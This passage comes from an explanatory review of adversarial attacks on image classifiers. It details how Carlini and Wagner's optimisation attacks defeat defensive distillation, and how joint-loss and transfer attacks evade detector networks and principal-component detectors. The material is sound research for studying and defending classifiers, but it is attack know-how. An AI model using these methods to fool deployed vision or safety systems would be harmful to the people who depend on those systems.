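| L∞ | Carlini and Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L∞ | Iterative gradient sign | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| L∞ | Fast gradient sign | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

DeepFool cannot target a chosen label, so a fair comparison uses the easiest target label for Carlini and Wagner's attack. In that case, their attack's average L2 distance was 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.11 and 0.85 for DeepFool. On ImageNet, the untargeted distances were 0.32 for their attack and 0.91 for DeepFool.

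Carlini and Wagner say their L0 and L2 attacks improve on earlier ones by a factor of two to ten. In their own results, the improvement over DeepFool and the better version of JSMA ranges from a factor of about 1.6 to 6.3. Their L∞ attack improved only slightly on the iterative method, and in one case it did worse. With the easiest target on CIFAR-10, its average distortion was 0.0092, compared with 0.0078 for the iterative method. The abstract's claim that their attacks are "never worse" is therefore slightly too strong.

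An independent comparison casts more doubt on the DeepFool figures. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports tests of both attacks on the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using Carlini's released code and a public library's version of DeepFool. Its median squared distances convert to L2 distances of 1.31 on MNIST and 0.15 on CIFAR-10 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, close to their own results. DeepFool's distances are 1.84 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10, the latter far below the 0.85 in the original comparison. DeepFool also beat their attack on three ImageNet networks. Carlini and Wagner had written their own version of DeepFool, which was probably weaker than the library's.

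The results for random targets replicated better. In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) ran the L2 attack with 1,000 steps for each value of *c*. The attack again reached every target, at average distances of 1.97 on MNIST, 0.39 on CIFAR-10 and 0.71 on ImageNet.

Larger images were easier to attack relative to their size. The L0 attack changed 410 pixels on ImageNet, less than 0.5% of the image, and 16 pixels on MNIST, 2% of the image. Nobody had published a targeted L0 attack on ImageNet before. JSMA would need about 2³⁶ operations per step on an Inception v3 image, because it searches for the best pair to change among 268,203 values.

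Carlini and Wagner also report that they could make Inception v3 misclassify photographs by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. This moves a value by one level out of 255, or 0.004, which nobody could see. Their untargeted attacks on ImageNet had an average L∞ distance of 0.004, though both gradient-sign methods did equally well there. They write elsewhere that the lowest bits are enough to produce any desired label, but their averages do not support this. The average distance was 0.006 for a random target and 0.01 for the least likely class, so at least some images needed changes of two levels or more.

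Papernot and colleagues had used JSMA to make a network classify an all-black image as each of the ten digits, and a person could recognise the 0, 2, 3 and 5 in the results. Carlini and Wagner repeated this with their own attacks, and none of the digits were recognisable. The earlier digits were recognisable partly because JSMA made changes that a better attack did not need.

These gains took more computing time. The L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though no attack took more than a few minutes per image, which is no obstacle to an attacker. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* reports that, on one ImageNet network, the L2 attack needed about 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, while DeepFool needed 7 and 37, respectively. The difference matters to a defender who wants to train on adversarial examples and has to run the attack repeatedly.

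### How defensive distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had introduced distillation to compress a large network into a smaller one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept the network the same size and used the procedure to make it harder to attack. It relies on a softmax with a temperature *T*, which divides every logit before exponentiation:

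$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}.$$

At *T* = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. At *T* = 100, the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the cat, dog and ship example give 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The defender then takes four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
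2. Run the teacher on all the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities, called soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

A soft label carries more information than an ordinary one. For a badly written 7, it might assign 60% to "7" and 40% to "1". Papernot and colleagues reasoned that an ordinary label forces the network to be overconfident about such an image, whereas soft labels should produce a smoother function with smaller gradients for an attacker to follow.

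They tested the defence with JSMA, which could change up to 112 values per image. For each dataset they took 100 images and tried to reach all nine wrong labels, 900 attempts in all. These are some of the success rates:

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

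On MNIST, the attack reached only four of the 900 targets at a temperature of 100. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature. In an overview of adversarial examples, OpenAI listed defensive distillation and adversarial training as the only two methods that had provided a significant defence.

Papernot and colleagues also estimated how much of an MNIST image an attacker had to change, and reported a rise from 1.55% to 14.08% of the pixels. But JSMA could change at most 112 of the 784 pixels (14.29%). Since nearly every attempt failed, the higher figure probably reflects this limit more than the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

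They acknowledged that other attacks, such as L-BFGS or the fast gradient sign method, might still work, but expected distillation to help against those too. They were more confident in the defence against attackers who knew of it, and wrote that it was not clear how such an attacker could adapt.

### Why the older attacks failed

In support of the defence, Papernot and colleagues had calculated that raising the temperature shrinks every derivative of the softmax output if the logits stay fixed. They expected the network to keep this lower sensitivity in its weights after the temperature returned to 1.

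However, the logits grow during training to compensate. The softmax divides every logit by 100, so the logits must be about 100 times as large to give the correct class a probability close to one and lower the loss. Carlini and Wagner checked this by adding up the absolute values of the ten logits for each image. The average total was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at *T* = 100.

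When the defender resets the temperature to 1, these large logits are no longer scaled down. Suppose the target's logit in an ordinary network is 1.2 below the leading class's. The target is then *e*^−1.2 ≈ 0.30 times as probable as the leader, and small changes to the image noticeably shift both probabilities. After distillation the gap is 120, and the ratio is *e*^−120, or about 10⁻⁵². The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the target's probability as exactly zero and the leader's as exactly one. The computed gradient of the probabilities is also zero, so an attack that follows it cannot take a first step. Yet the nearest adversarial example may be no further away than before, as in the two-pixel example.

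For targeted attacks with cross-entropy, the problem is purely numerical. The exact slope of −log *F*ₜ does not vanish, but a program loses it by rounding *F*ₜ to zero before taking the logarithm. Carlini and Wagner found two ways to fix this for L-BFGS. The attacker can replace cross-entropy with their logit loss *f*₆, or divide the logits by *T* before applying the softmax, which brings the gap of 120 back to 1.2.

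Several of Papernot and colleagues' own results fit this explanation:

- At a temperature of 1, where the network trains on soft labels but has no reason to enlarge its logits, JSMA still reached 91% of its targets on MNIST.
- When they replaced the teacher's probabilities with fixed soft labels of about 0.9 for the correct class, the attack succeeded 86% of the time. They concluded that the teacher's information about similar classes was essential, but fixed soft labels also leave out the high temperature.
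- On CIFAR-10, a network distilled at *T* = 20 had an accuracy of 81.39%. Its average confidence was 81.06%, with wrong answers counted as zero, so it was more than 99% confident in its correct answers.
- At *T* = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 images, against 8 images without distillation. They had computed these gradients in 32-bit arithmetic, where such values are barely distinguishable from zero.

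JSMA has two versions, which fail on distilled networks for different reasons. The version Papernot and colleagues used to test distillation relies on the softmax output, so its gradients vanish too. Their original version uses the logits, which avoids this problem, but Carlini and Wagner found that it also failed. It selects a pair of pixels only if changing them raises the target's logit and lowers the sum of all the others. This treats every logit as equally important, even though lowering the highest logit from 10 to 0 changes the output greatly and raising the lowest from −100 to −90 has practically no effect. JSMA may therefore reject a change that raises the target's logit by 10 because it also raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even though the change would help the attacker.

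Carlini and Wagner say that distillation magnifies this flaw by making the logits larger, but larger logits cannot be the whole explanation. If every logit grows by the same factor, the scores of all pixel pairs also grow by a common factor, and JSMA selects the same pairs as before. Distillation must also change how the logits vary relative to one another, perhaps because the logits of very unlikely classes fluctuate more.

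The fast gradient sign method fails at first because the gradients are zero. Dividing the logits by *T* makes L-BFGS succeed, but the fast gradient sign method still fails, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why.

### Attacks adapted to distillation

The short paper of July 2016 needed only small changes to JSMA. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by *T*, took gradients of the resulting probabilities $\hat F$, and changed one pixel at a time instead of two. At each step they picked the pixel *p* with the largest value of

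$$2\,\frac{\partial \hat F(x)_t}{\partial x_p} - \sum_j \frac{\partial \hat F(x)_j}{\partial x_p}.$$

Because probabilities add up to one, the sum on the right is zero. The rule therefore amounts to picking the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

With *T* = 100, the modified JSMA attack reached the target on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed an average of 36.4 pixels, which Carlini and Wagner reported as 4.7%. The published success rate for unmodified JSMA at that temperature was 0.45%, so changing a few lines of the attack removed nearly all of the apparent protection. On an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and needed to change 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner warned that comparing the two networks this way was not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

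The three attacks of August 2016 needed no such tuning because they already worked with logits. They reached every target on distilled networks as well. The average distortions for a random target were:

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

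Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. This is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 distillation raised the L2 and L∞ distances by about 80%. The changes to the images were still tiny, since an L2 distance of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by less than three levels out of 255.

Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 to test whether higher temperatures made them more robust, which would increase the distance to the nearest adversarial example. JSMA's success fell steeply as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported. But the average distance to the adversarial examples that the L2 attack found had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). Chen and colleagues later obtained 100% success with the same attack at a range of temperatures on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

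The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, gives similar results without using gradients. It relies only on the label that the network outputs, so vanishing gradients cannot hinder it. It starts from an image that already has a wrong label and takes small random steps towards the original, keeping only those that leave the label wrong. It may need more than a million predictions for one image. When squared distances are converted to distances, the changes it needed were about 8% larger on a distilled MNIST network than on an ordinary one, and about 50% larger on CIFAR-10. Distillation may therefore have given the CIFAR-10 network some real robustness, but with only one network of each kind, the difference could also be due to chance in training.

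### Transfer from an undefended network

An attacker can also avoid the distilled network's gradients by making adversarial examples on an ordinary network and relying on them to transfer to the distilled one. Carlini and Wagner raised the confidence margin κ to make the images transfer.

They first trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training data. The share of adversarial examples that transferred from one to the other rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at about κ = 20. At that margin, the first network assigns the target class a probability at least *e*²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times that of any other class. When the second network was distilled, transfer required more confident adversarial examples and reached 100% only at κ = 40.

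When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a distilled network, Carlini and Wagner's attack was less successful. Its success rate peaked at nearly 88%, also at κ = 40, and then declined, probably because the optimiser could no longer find images with so large a margin. Chen and colleagues' own variant, EAD, reached nearly 99% at κ = 50. It adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes, which concentrates the changes on fewer pixels. The iterative gradient method, which has no confidence setting, stayed below 2%.

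*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel et al., 2016) describes another attack, which runs the fast gradient sign method on a substitute model trained on the distilled network's labels. The method failed when applied directly to distilled MNIST networks, but it succeeded through the substitute at all three temperatures tested (5, 10 and 100). The method can therefore find adversarial examples for distilled networks, but not by using those networks' own gradients. The paper calls this effect gradient masking, and the later work on obfuscated gradients treats it as a much more general problem.

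### The inventors' response

Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported further tests in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* on 19 July 2016, the same month as Carlini and Wagner's short paper. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the fast gradient sign method fooled an ordinary network 88.03% of the time and a network distilled at *T* = 100 less than 1.5% of the time. The report does not mention Carlini and Wagner or say whether it is a reply to them. It also does not answer Carlini and Wagner's objection, because it tests one more existing attack that nobody had adapted to the defence.

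Papernot and McDaniel (2017) conceded in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that attackers could now evade the original method in two ways, by transfer from an undefended network and by optimisation attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's. Earlier that year, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) had written in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* that no completely effective defence yet existed.

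The revised version drops the high temperature and keeps *T* at 1 throughout. The defender trains a first network normally, then runs it about 20 times on each training image while randomly switching off some of its neurons, a technique called dropout. If the logits vary a lot between runs, the network is uncertain about that image. The defender records the variance σ and trains a second network with one additional class, for outliers. The new label for an image divides the probability between its correct class and the outlier class:

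$$k_{\text{correct}} = 1 - \alpha\,\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\max}}, \qquad k_{\text{outlier}} = \alpha\,\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\max}}.$$

With α = 0.9, the value they used, an image with half the maximum variance gets 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for "outlier". They also added a term to the training loss to protect against very small changes. They hoped the second network would either label an adversarial example correctly or classify it as an outlier.

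Papernot and McDaniel tested this on MNIST only. The defended network's accuracy was 97.28%, against 98.41% for an undefended network, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary images. Three attacks fooled the undefended network more than 90% of the time. The new defence handled a large fraction of the adversarial examples from JSMA and the fast gradient method when the L2 distance was below 4. An optimisation attack modelled on Carlini and Wagner's could still evade the defence with κ between 2 and 2.5. Because an attacker can choose κ, the result in that range determines how strong the defence is.

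The transfer tests were more encouraging. Adversarial examples made on other networks, defended or not, fooled the new version about as often as direct attacks did. If the new version had only masked its gradients, the transferred examples should have fooled it clearly more often than direct attacks. Papernot and McDaniel took this as a sign that gradient masking was less likely, but called their evaluation preliminary.

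Later surveys mention the revised version but report no independent test of it. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes it as a fix for numerical instabilities. It says only that Carlini and Wagner's attacks "are claimed to be successful" against distillation, although Carlini had released *Defensive Distillation Attack Code* so that others could train and attack a distilled network. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) calls the revision an attempt to get around gradient masking, and repeats its authors' view that the method's main attraction is that the defender need not generate adversarial examples.

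## Can a second neural network detect adversarial examples?

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of adversarial examples, from seven papers that had appeared within about a year. They could not get the code for seven of the ten, even after asking, so they rebuilt those detectors themselves. They ran up to three tests on each detector, one for each level of attacker knowledge.

An attacker who knew a detector completely and adapted the attack to it could evade any of the ten. Evading five of them took no more distortion than fooling the classifier alone. Three others, all neural networks trained on adversarial examples, raised the necessary distortion by 8% to 34%. The remaining two helped substantially only on the simple images of MNIST, since on CIFAR-10 the changes needed to evade them were still invisible.

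Carlini and Wagner held their own attacks to a strict standard. They required each attack to leave the detector no better than random guessing, even if the defender tolerated a false positive rate of 50%. In practice, a defender would want to flag well under 1% of ordinary images.

### Why detection seemed the easier task

No defence had yet classified adversarial examples correctly, and researchers largely considered detecting them easier, as Tramèr (2021) notes in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. A detector only has to determine whether someone has tampered with a picture, not recognise that the altered picture shows a cat. A warning is useful even without the correct label. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a face-recognition system could respond to one by asking a person to check.

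*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) argued that detection had to be possible in principle. Its co-authors included Papernot and McDaniel, two of the inventors of defensive distillation. A classifier does well on new images that come from the same distribution as its training images. If adversarial examples came from that distribution, the classifier would label them correctly. It mislabels them, so they must differ statistically from ordinary images, and a large enough sample will reveal the difference.

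This argument does not establish that a defender can build a working detector. Adversarial examples might differ from ordinary images only in that the classifier gets them wrong, which nobody can observe without knowing the true labels. Each attack also produces its own distribution of images, so a detector trained on one attack may be useless against another.

Metzen and colleagues at first thought detection would be hard because the changes are so small. They explained their success by geometry. If the boundary between two classes runs close to the ordinary images and almost parallel to them, an adversarial example has to leave the region of ordinary images in the direction of that boundary. A small network can learn to recognise such departures as long as their directions are consistent, but an attacker does not have to keep them consistent.

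### An extra class for adversarial images

Grosse and colleagues built the detector into the classifier:

1. Train a network on the ordinary images and their labels.
2. Make adversarial examples for this network from the training images.
3. Train a new network on both sets, with one additional class for all the adversarial examples. On MNIST this gives eleven classes, ten digits and "adversarial".

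They then attacked the new network directly, using its own parameters. On MNIST, it recognised 99.8% to 100% of the images made with the fast gradient sign method at ε of 0.2 or more. It recognised 84% of those from JSMA, which could change up to 80 pixels, and the other 16% fooled it. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the network wrongly flagged about 0.5% of them.

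Their other results were less encouraging. JSMA images fooled a network trained only on gradient-sign images 90% of the time. On a dataset of Android apps, some of them malware, the extra class barely helped against the fast gradient sign method, which still fooled the network about 92% of the time. The extra class did make JSMA change 5.8 features of an app instead of 2.3, which Grosse and colleagues counted as a gain for the defender.

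They also checked for the problem that had made distillation fail, where images made on another network worked better than direct attacks. Here direct attacks worked better. They fooled the MNIST network 16% of the time, while JSMA images made on a substitute fooled it 2.7% of the time if the substitute had no extra class and about 6.7% if it had one. The check found no sign of masked gradients, but it used the same weak attacks as the other tests, so it couldn't show what a stronger one would do. In a footnote to a later version of the paper, they concede that optimisation-based attacks defeat the method, though these attacks need more computation.

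### A separate yes-or-no network

Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones. A defender could put such a network in front of any existing classifier. The detector was at least 99% accurate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, when the adversarial images for both training and testing were made with the gradient-sign method.

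Gong and colleagues also tried to evade the detector. They took clean test images and images that already fooled the classifier, and altered both with a gradient-sign attack, this time against the detector. The detector still flagged nearly all of them, and Gong and colleagues concluded that it is difficult to disguise adversarial examples. But they targeted only the detector in this second attack and did not search for one change that would fool both networks. The detector had probably learned to recognise the traces of gradient-sign steps, in which case another such step would only have added more of those traces.

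Gong and colleagues also reported limits in their own tests. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 adversarial images with ε = 0.03 caught nearly all those made with ε = 0.03, 0.1 or 0.3, but only 0.3% of those made with ε = 0.01. A detector trained on gradient-sign images did badly on JSMA images, and vice versa, although training on both kinds restored the accuracy to over 99%. These limits are serious because better attacks make smaller changes to the image.

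### A detector on the inner layers

Metzen and colleagues attached a small detector network to one of the classifier's inner layers, which represents the image as more abstract features. They trained the classifier first, froze its weights, and then trained the detector on the original images and an equal number of adversarial ones. The detector outputs the probability that the input is adversarial.

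On CIFAR-10, the classifier was a 32-layer network with 91.3% accuracy. The detector's accuracy exceeded 80% for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and 90% for every attack that reduced it below 10%. These attacks included DeepFool and the iterative gradient method. On ten classes of ImageNet, the detector's accuracy was at least 85% for every attack except an iterative one with small L2 changes, where it did no better than chance. A detector trained on larger changes from the same attack caught 78% of these images, so they were detectable and the first detector's training had got stuck.

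Unlike the other two groups, Metzen and colleagues also designed an attack on both networks at once. Write *J*ₖ for the classifier's loss on the true label and *J*ₐ for the detector's loss on the answer "adversarial". The attacker wants to raise both, and repeats the step

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\left[(1-\sigma)\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J_k) + \sigma\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J_a)\right],$$

clipping every pixel to within ε of its original value. The weight σ divides the effort between the two networks. Where both gradients favour the same direction, a pixel moves by the full α. Where they conflict and σ is 0.3, it moves by 0.4α in the direction that fools the classifier.

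With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, and no pixel changing by more than one level out of 255, Metzen and colleagues' joint attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 30% and their own detector's to near chance. They then trained a second version of the detector against this attack, choosing a new random σ each time, and its accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ they tried. Carlini and Wagner describe testing only the first version, so their results don't establish how well such adversarially trained detectors resist attack.

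### A strong attack that ignores the detector

Carlini and Wagner confirmed that simple attacks were easy to detect. Their copy of Grosse's defence caught nearly all images from the fast gradient sign method and JSMA, and their copy of Metzen's caught 99%. They then retrained each detector on adversarial examples from their own L2 attack and tested it on new ones made against the classifier alone. This favoured the defender, who normally can't know which attack to train for.

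Both detectors passed on MNIST. The network with the extra class flagged 98.5% of the adversarial examples and classified half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1% fooled it. Gong's separate network detected 98%. Both also detected targeted examples after training on untargeted ones, and high-confidence examples after training on low-confidence ones. These results alone would suggest a successful defence against the strongest attack then available.

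Metzen's detector did much worse on CIFAR-10. It was hard to train and very sensitive to the training settings. The best version caught 81% of adversarial examples but wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. If one image in a hundred were adversarial, about 97% of the images it flagged would be ordinary. Carlini and Wagner tried larger detectors, other layers, additional regularisation and several detectors together, but none of these worked substantially better. They did not test this design on MNIST because it requires a type of network that badly overfits on that dataset.

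### Joining the classifier and the detector

The existing attack works unchanged against the defence with the extra class. The defended network is an ordinary classifier with eleven outputs, and the logit loss *f*₆ already requires the target's logit to exceed every other, including the one for "adversarial". An attacker who targets a digit therefore also evades detection.

For a separate detector, Carlini and Wagner created the same situation artificially. Let *Z*_F be the classifier's logits for its *N* classes, and let *Z*_D be the detector's score before conversion to a probability, which is positive when the detector considers the image adversarial. They defined a combined classifier *G* with *N* + 1 classes. Its first *N* entries are simply the classifier's logits. The extra entry, for "adversarial", is the highest of those logits, *m*, multiplied by one plus the detector's score:

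$$G_{\text{adversarial}} = m\,(1 + Z_D).$$

Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 5. If the detector's score is 0.3, the extra entry is 1.3 × 5 = 6.5, which is the largest, so *G* labels the image adversarial. If the score is −0.2, the extra entry is 0.8 × 5 = 4, and *G* keeps the classifier's label. The attacker runs the L2 attack with *G*'s outputs in place of the classifier's logits, and any image that *G* assigns to the target class fools both networks.

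This works only if the highest logit is positive. If the highest logit is −5, the same two scores give −6.5 and −4, so *G* would pass the image that the detector flags and flag the one that it accepts. Carlini and Wagner do not mention this condition. An attacker can always meet it by adding the same constant to all the logits, which does not change any label, or avoid it by adding the detector's score to the highest logit instead of multiplying.

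The loss takes a simple form once the target has the classifier's highest logit, *m*. If the detector still flags the image, the target trails the extra class by

$$(Z_D + 1)\,m - m = Z_D\, m,$$

which is 1.5 in the first example. Gradient descent reduces this gap mainly by lowering the detector's score. When the score falls below zero, the extra class drops behind the target and, with κ = 0, stops affecting the loss. The attack then spends no more distortion on the detector unless the score rises again.

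Carlini and Wagner kept *G* "mostly linear" because no single *c* works well for a loss that varies too widely during the search. They had preferred logits to probabilities in their original attacks for the same reason. *G* isn't strictly linear, because it multiplies two scores, but its values stay moderate. When they built a similar function around a detector that computes its output from the classifier's probabilities, the attack failed and the detector still detected 60% of the images.

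In a conference talk, Carlini and Wagner gave a simpler method that adds a loss for the detector to the loss for the classifier and minimises the sum together with the distance. The weighting between the two losses matters a great deal. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) describe how such an attack can use up its permitted distortion pushing the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the correct label. They add that a weighting that suits the end of a search may not suit its start.

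### What the detectors cost the attacker

The adapted attacks succeeded against all three detectors, with a 100% success rate against the two on MNIST. The table gives the average L2 distance to the adversarial examples.

| Detector | Dataset | Without detector | With detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Gong and colleagues | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
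| Metzen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |

Even the largest increase left the images indistinguishable from the originals. Carlini and Wagner wrote that they reported the MNIST results in detail because neither Grosse nor Gong claimed robustness on CIFAR-10, although Gong and colleagues had reported CIFAR-10 results. According to Carlini and Wagner's summary, the increase on CIFAR-10 was 8% for Grosse's detector and 24% for Gong's, so Gong's did somewhat better there in relative terms than on MNIST.

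Carlini and Wagner explain the failure by arguing that if adversarial examples can fool one network, it makes sense that they can fool two. An attacker can follow the gradients of a detector trained by gradient descent, as with any such network. What matters to the attacker is how far the nearest image that fools both networks is from the original, even if, as Metzen and colleagues correctly reasoned, such images are a small subset of those that fool the classifier.

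Adding a detector need not greatly increase the change needed to fool the whole system. An image has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the change that fools the detector can be nearly perpendicular to the change that fools the classifier. Perpendicular changes combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle. If fooling the classifier takes a change of 0.169 and fooling the detector takes a perpendicular change of 0.15, fooling both takes about 0.227, as in the last row of the table. This is only a rough picture because real networks are not linear, but it shows how a detector that is almost as hard to fool as the classifier can increase the required change by only a third.

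Carlini and Wagner also call trained networks the least effective of the detectors they studied. Their own measurements do not support this, since five other detectors did not force an attacker to change the input any more than an undefended classifier did. The trained detectors were among the few that required larger changes, though the increase was far too small to matter.

### Attacks without the detector's parameters

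Carlini and Wagner tested whether keeping the detector secret would stop the attack. They split the MNIST training set in half and trained one network with Grosse's extra class on each half. They attacked the first network with full knowledge of it and a high confidence margin, then tried the images on the second. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, at an average L2 distance of 5.3.

That distance is more than twice the 2.26 needed with full knowledge, but the detector accounts for little of the increase. Adversarial examples need more distortion to transfer even between two undefended networks. In that case the same procedure also succeeded 98% of the time, at a distance of 5.1, so the extra class increased the distance by only 4%. Gong's detector gave identical results.

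When testing Metzen's detector, Carlini and Wagner assumed that the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. Images that only just evaded one detector also evaded a second one, trained on the other half of the data, 84% of the time. Using a higher confidence margin raised this rate to 98%. It also increased the distortion by a further 28%, but the changes to the images remained invisible.

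Detectors that use a classifier's inner layers stayed popular. In 2020 Sperl and colleagues published Dense Layer Analysis, which uses a second network to examine the activity of the classifier's fully connected layers. They reported an accuracy of at least 73.9% across five attacks. Bryniarski and colleagues then attacked it in steps that each targeted one network, after removing the part of the step that would affect the other. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0%, and the detector did worse than random guessing.

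## Do adversarial examples leave a statistical trace?

The other seven detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested do not use a second neural network, and each relies instead on a claim about adversarial examples, such as that they alter parts of an image that vary little among ordinary pictures, or that their wrong labels are unstable. If such a claim held for every adversarial example, any image that fooled the classifier would carry the trace, so a better attack would not evade the detector. An attacker can refute the claim by making adversarial examples that lack the trace and are still close to the original images.

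### The least-used directions of an image

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of images varies. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all those before it. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and therefore 784 components, and its coefficients along them describe it completely. Ordinary images differ very little along the last components.

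Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, reported that adversarial images have unusually large coefficients there. Their detector works in three steps:

1. Compute the components from the training images.
2. Express a new image in these components and divide each coefficient by its standard deviation among the training images, which is called whitening.
3. Take the variance of the last coefficients (from the 700th on MNIST, and from the 2,500th of 3,072 on CIFAR-10) and flag the image if it is too large.

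Detection success here means the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. It was 100% for the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For an iterative attack, it was 100% on MNIST and about 92% to 93% on the other two.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade the detector by adding a penalty to the attack that kept the variance within one standard deviation of its average for ordinary images. With this penalty, the attack produced no adversarial digits on MNIST and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images.

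Carlini and Wagner confirmed that the trace also appears on MNIST with their own L2 attack, then looked for its cause. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the border pixels are almost always zero. The last principal components consist mainly of these pixels, and the last 74 together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Whitening divides these components by numbers close to zero, so even a faint grey on the border produces an enormous coefficient. This probably explains why, in the original paper, every gradient-sign image on MNIST lay more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for ordinary images.

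The trace therefore came from the border that MNIST's creators put around the digits. An attack that ignores the detector changes this border slightly, but it doesn't need to. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples that differed from the originals only in the first components. The late coefficients didn't change, so the detector gave each altered image the same score as its original. In their talk on the study, Carlini and Wagner described this as changing only the regions that normal images also use. The penalty that Hendrycks and Gimpel had tried probably failed because the permitted range on MNIST is so narrow that changing a single border pixel by 1/255 puts the image outside it.

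On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference in the principal components. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found one, and empty borders cannot explain it because CIFAR-10 photographs fill the frame. Hendrycks and Gimpel used a different attack, whose gradient-sign steps change every pixel by the same amount and so spread the change over all the components. They also measured the variance of whitened coefficients, while Carlini and Wagner compared the average size of each unwhitened coefficient. Because of these differences, Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence against the detector than their explanation of the MNIST result.

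### Removing the late components

If adversarial examples depend on the late components, a classifier that never sees those components should be harder to fool. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) proposed training on the first components only. This is meant to make the classifier itself more robust, although Carlini and Wagner included it among their ten detection methods.

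The reasoning is clearest for a linear classifier. Suppose two components are equally useful for telling two classes apart, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other 0.1. The classifier needs a weight of 1 on the first and 10 on the second to give them equal influence. An attacker who moves the image by 0.1 along the first component changes the score by 0.1, but the same movement along the second changes it by 1. Dropping the second component therefore removes the attacker's more efficient direction, though the classifier also loses some information.

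Bhagoji and colleagues tested this against attackers who knew about the defence. For a linear classifier on MNIST, keeping 80 components raised the L2 change needed to make it misclassify half the images from 0.16 to 0.95, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. They also ran Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on a small network without convolutional layers. Within an L2 distance of 1.0, the attack fooled the network on about 65% of images without the defence and 29.5% when keeping 40 components.

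Carlini and Wagner trained 26 versions of the same small network, keeping between 9 and 784 components. The version with 25 components was the hardest to fool, requiring nearly three times as much distortion as the version with all 784. This supports Bhagoji and colleagues' claim about that kind of network. However, almost any ordinary convolutional network was even harder to fool and more accurate, at 99.5% compared with about 97%.

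A convolutional network takes an image as input and cannot use a list of 25 coefficients, so Carlini and Wagner tested another design by Bhagoji and colleagues. It reduces the image to its first principal components, converts the result back into pixels and gives it to a convolutional network. This network was no more robust than an undefended one. Bhagoji and colleagues had also reported only a marginal gain for a convolutional network.

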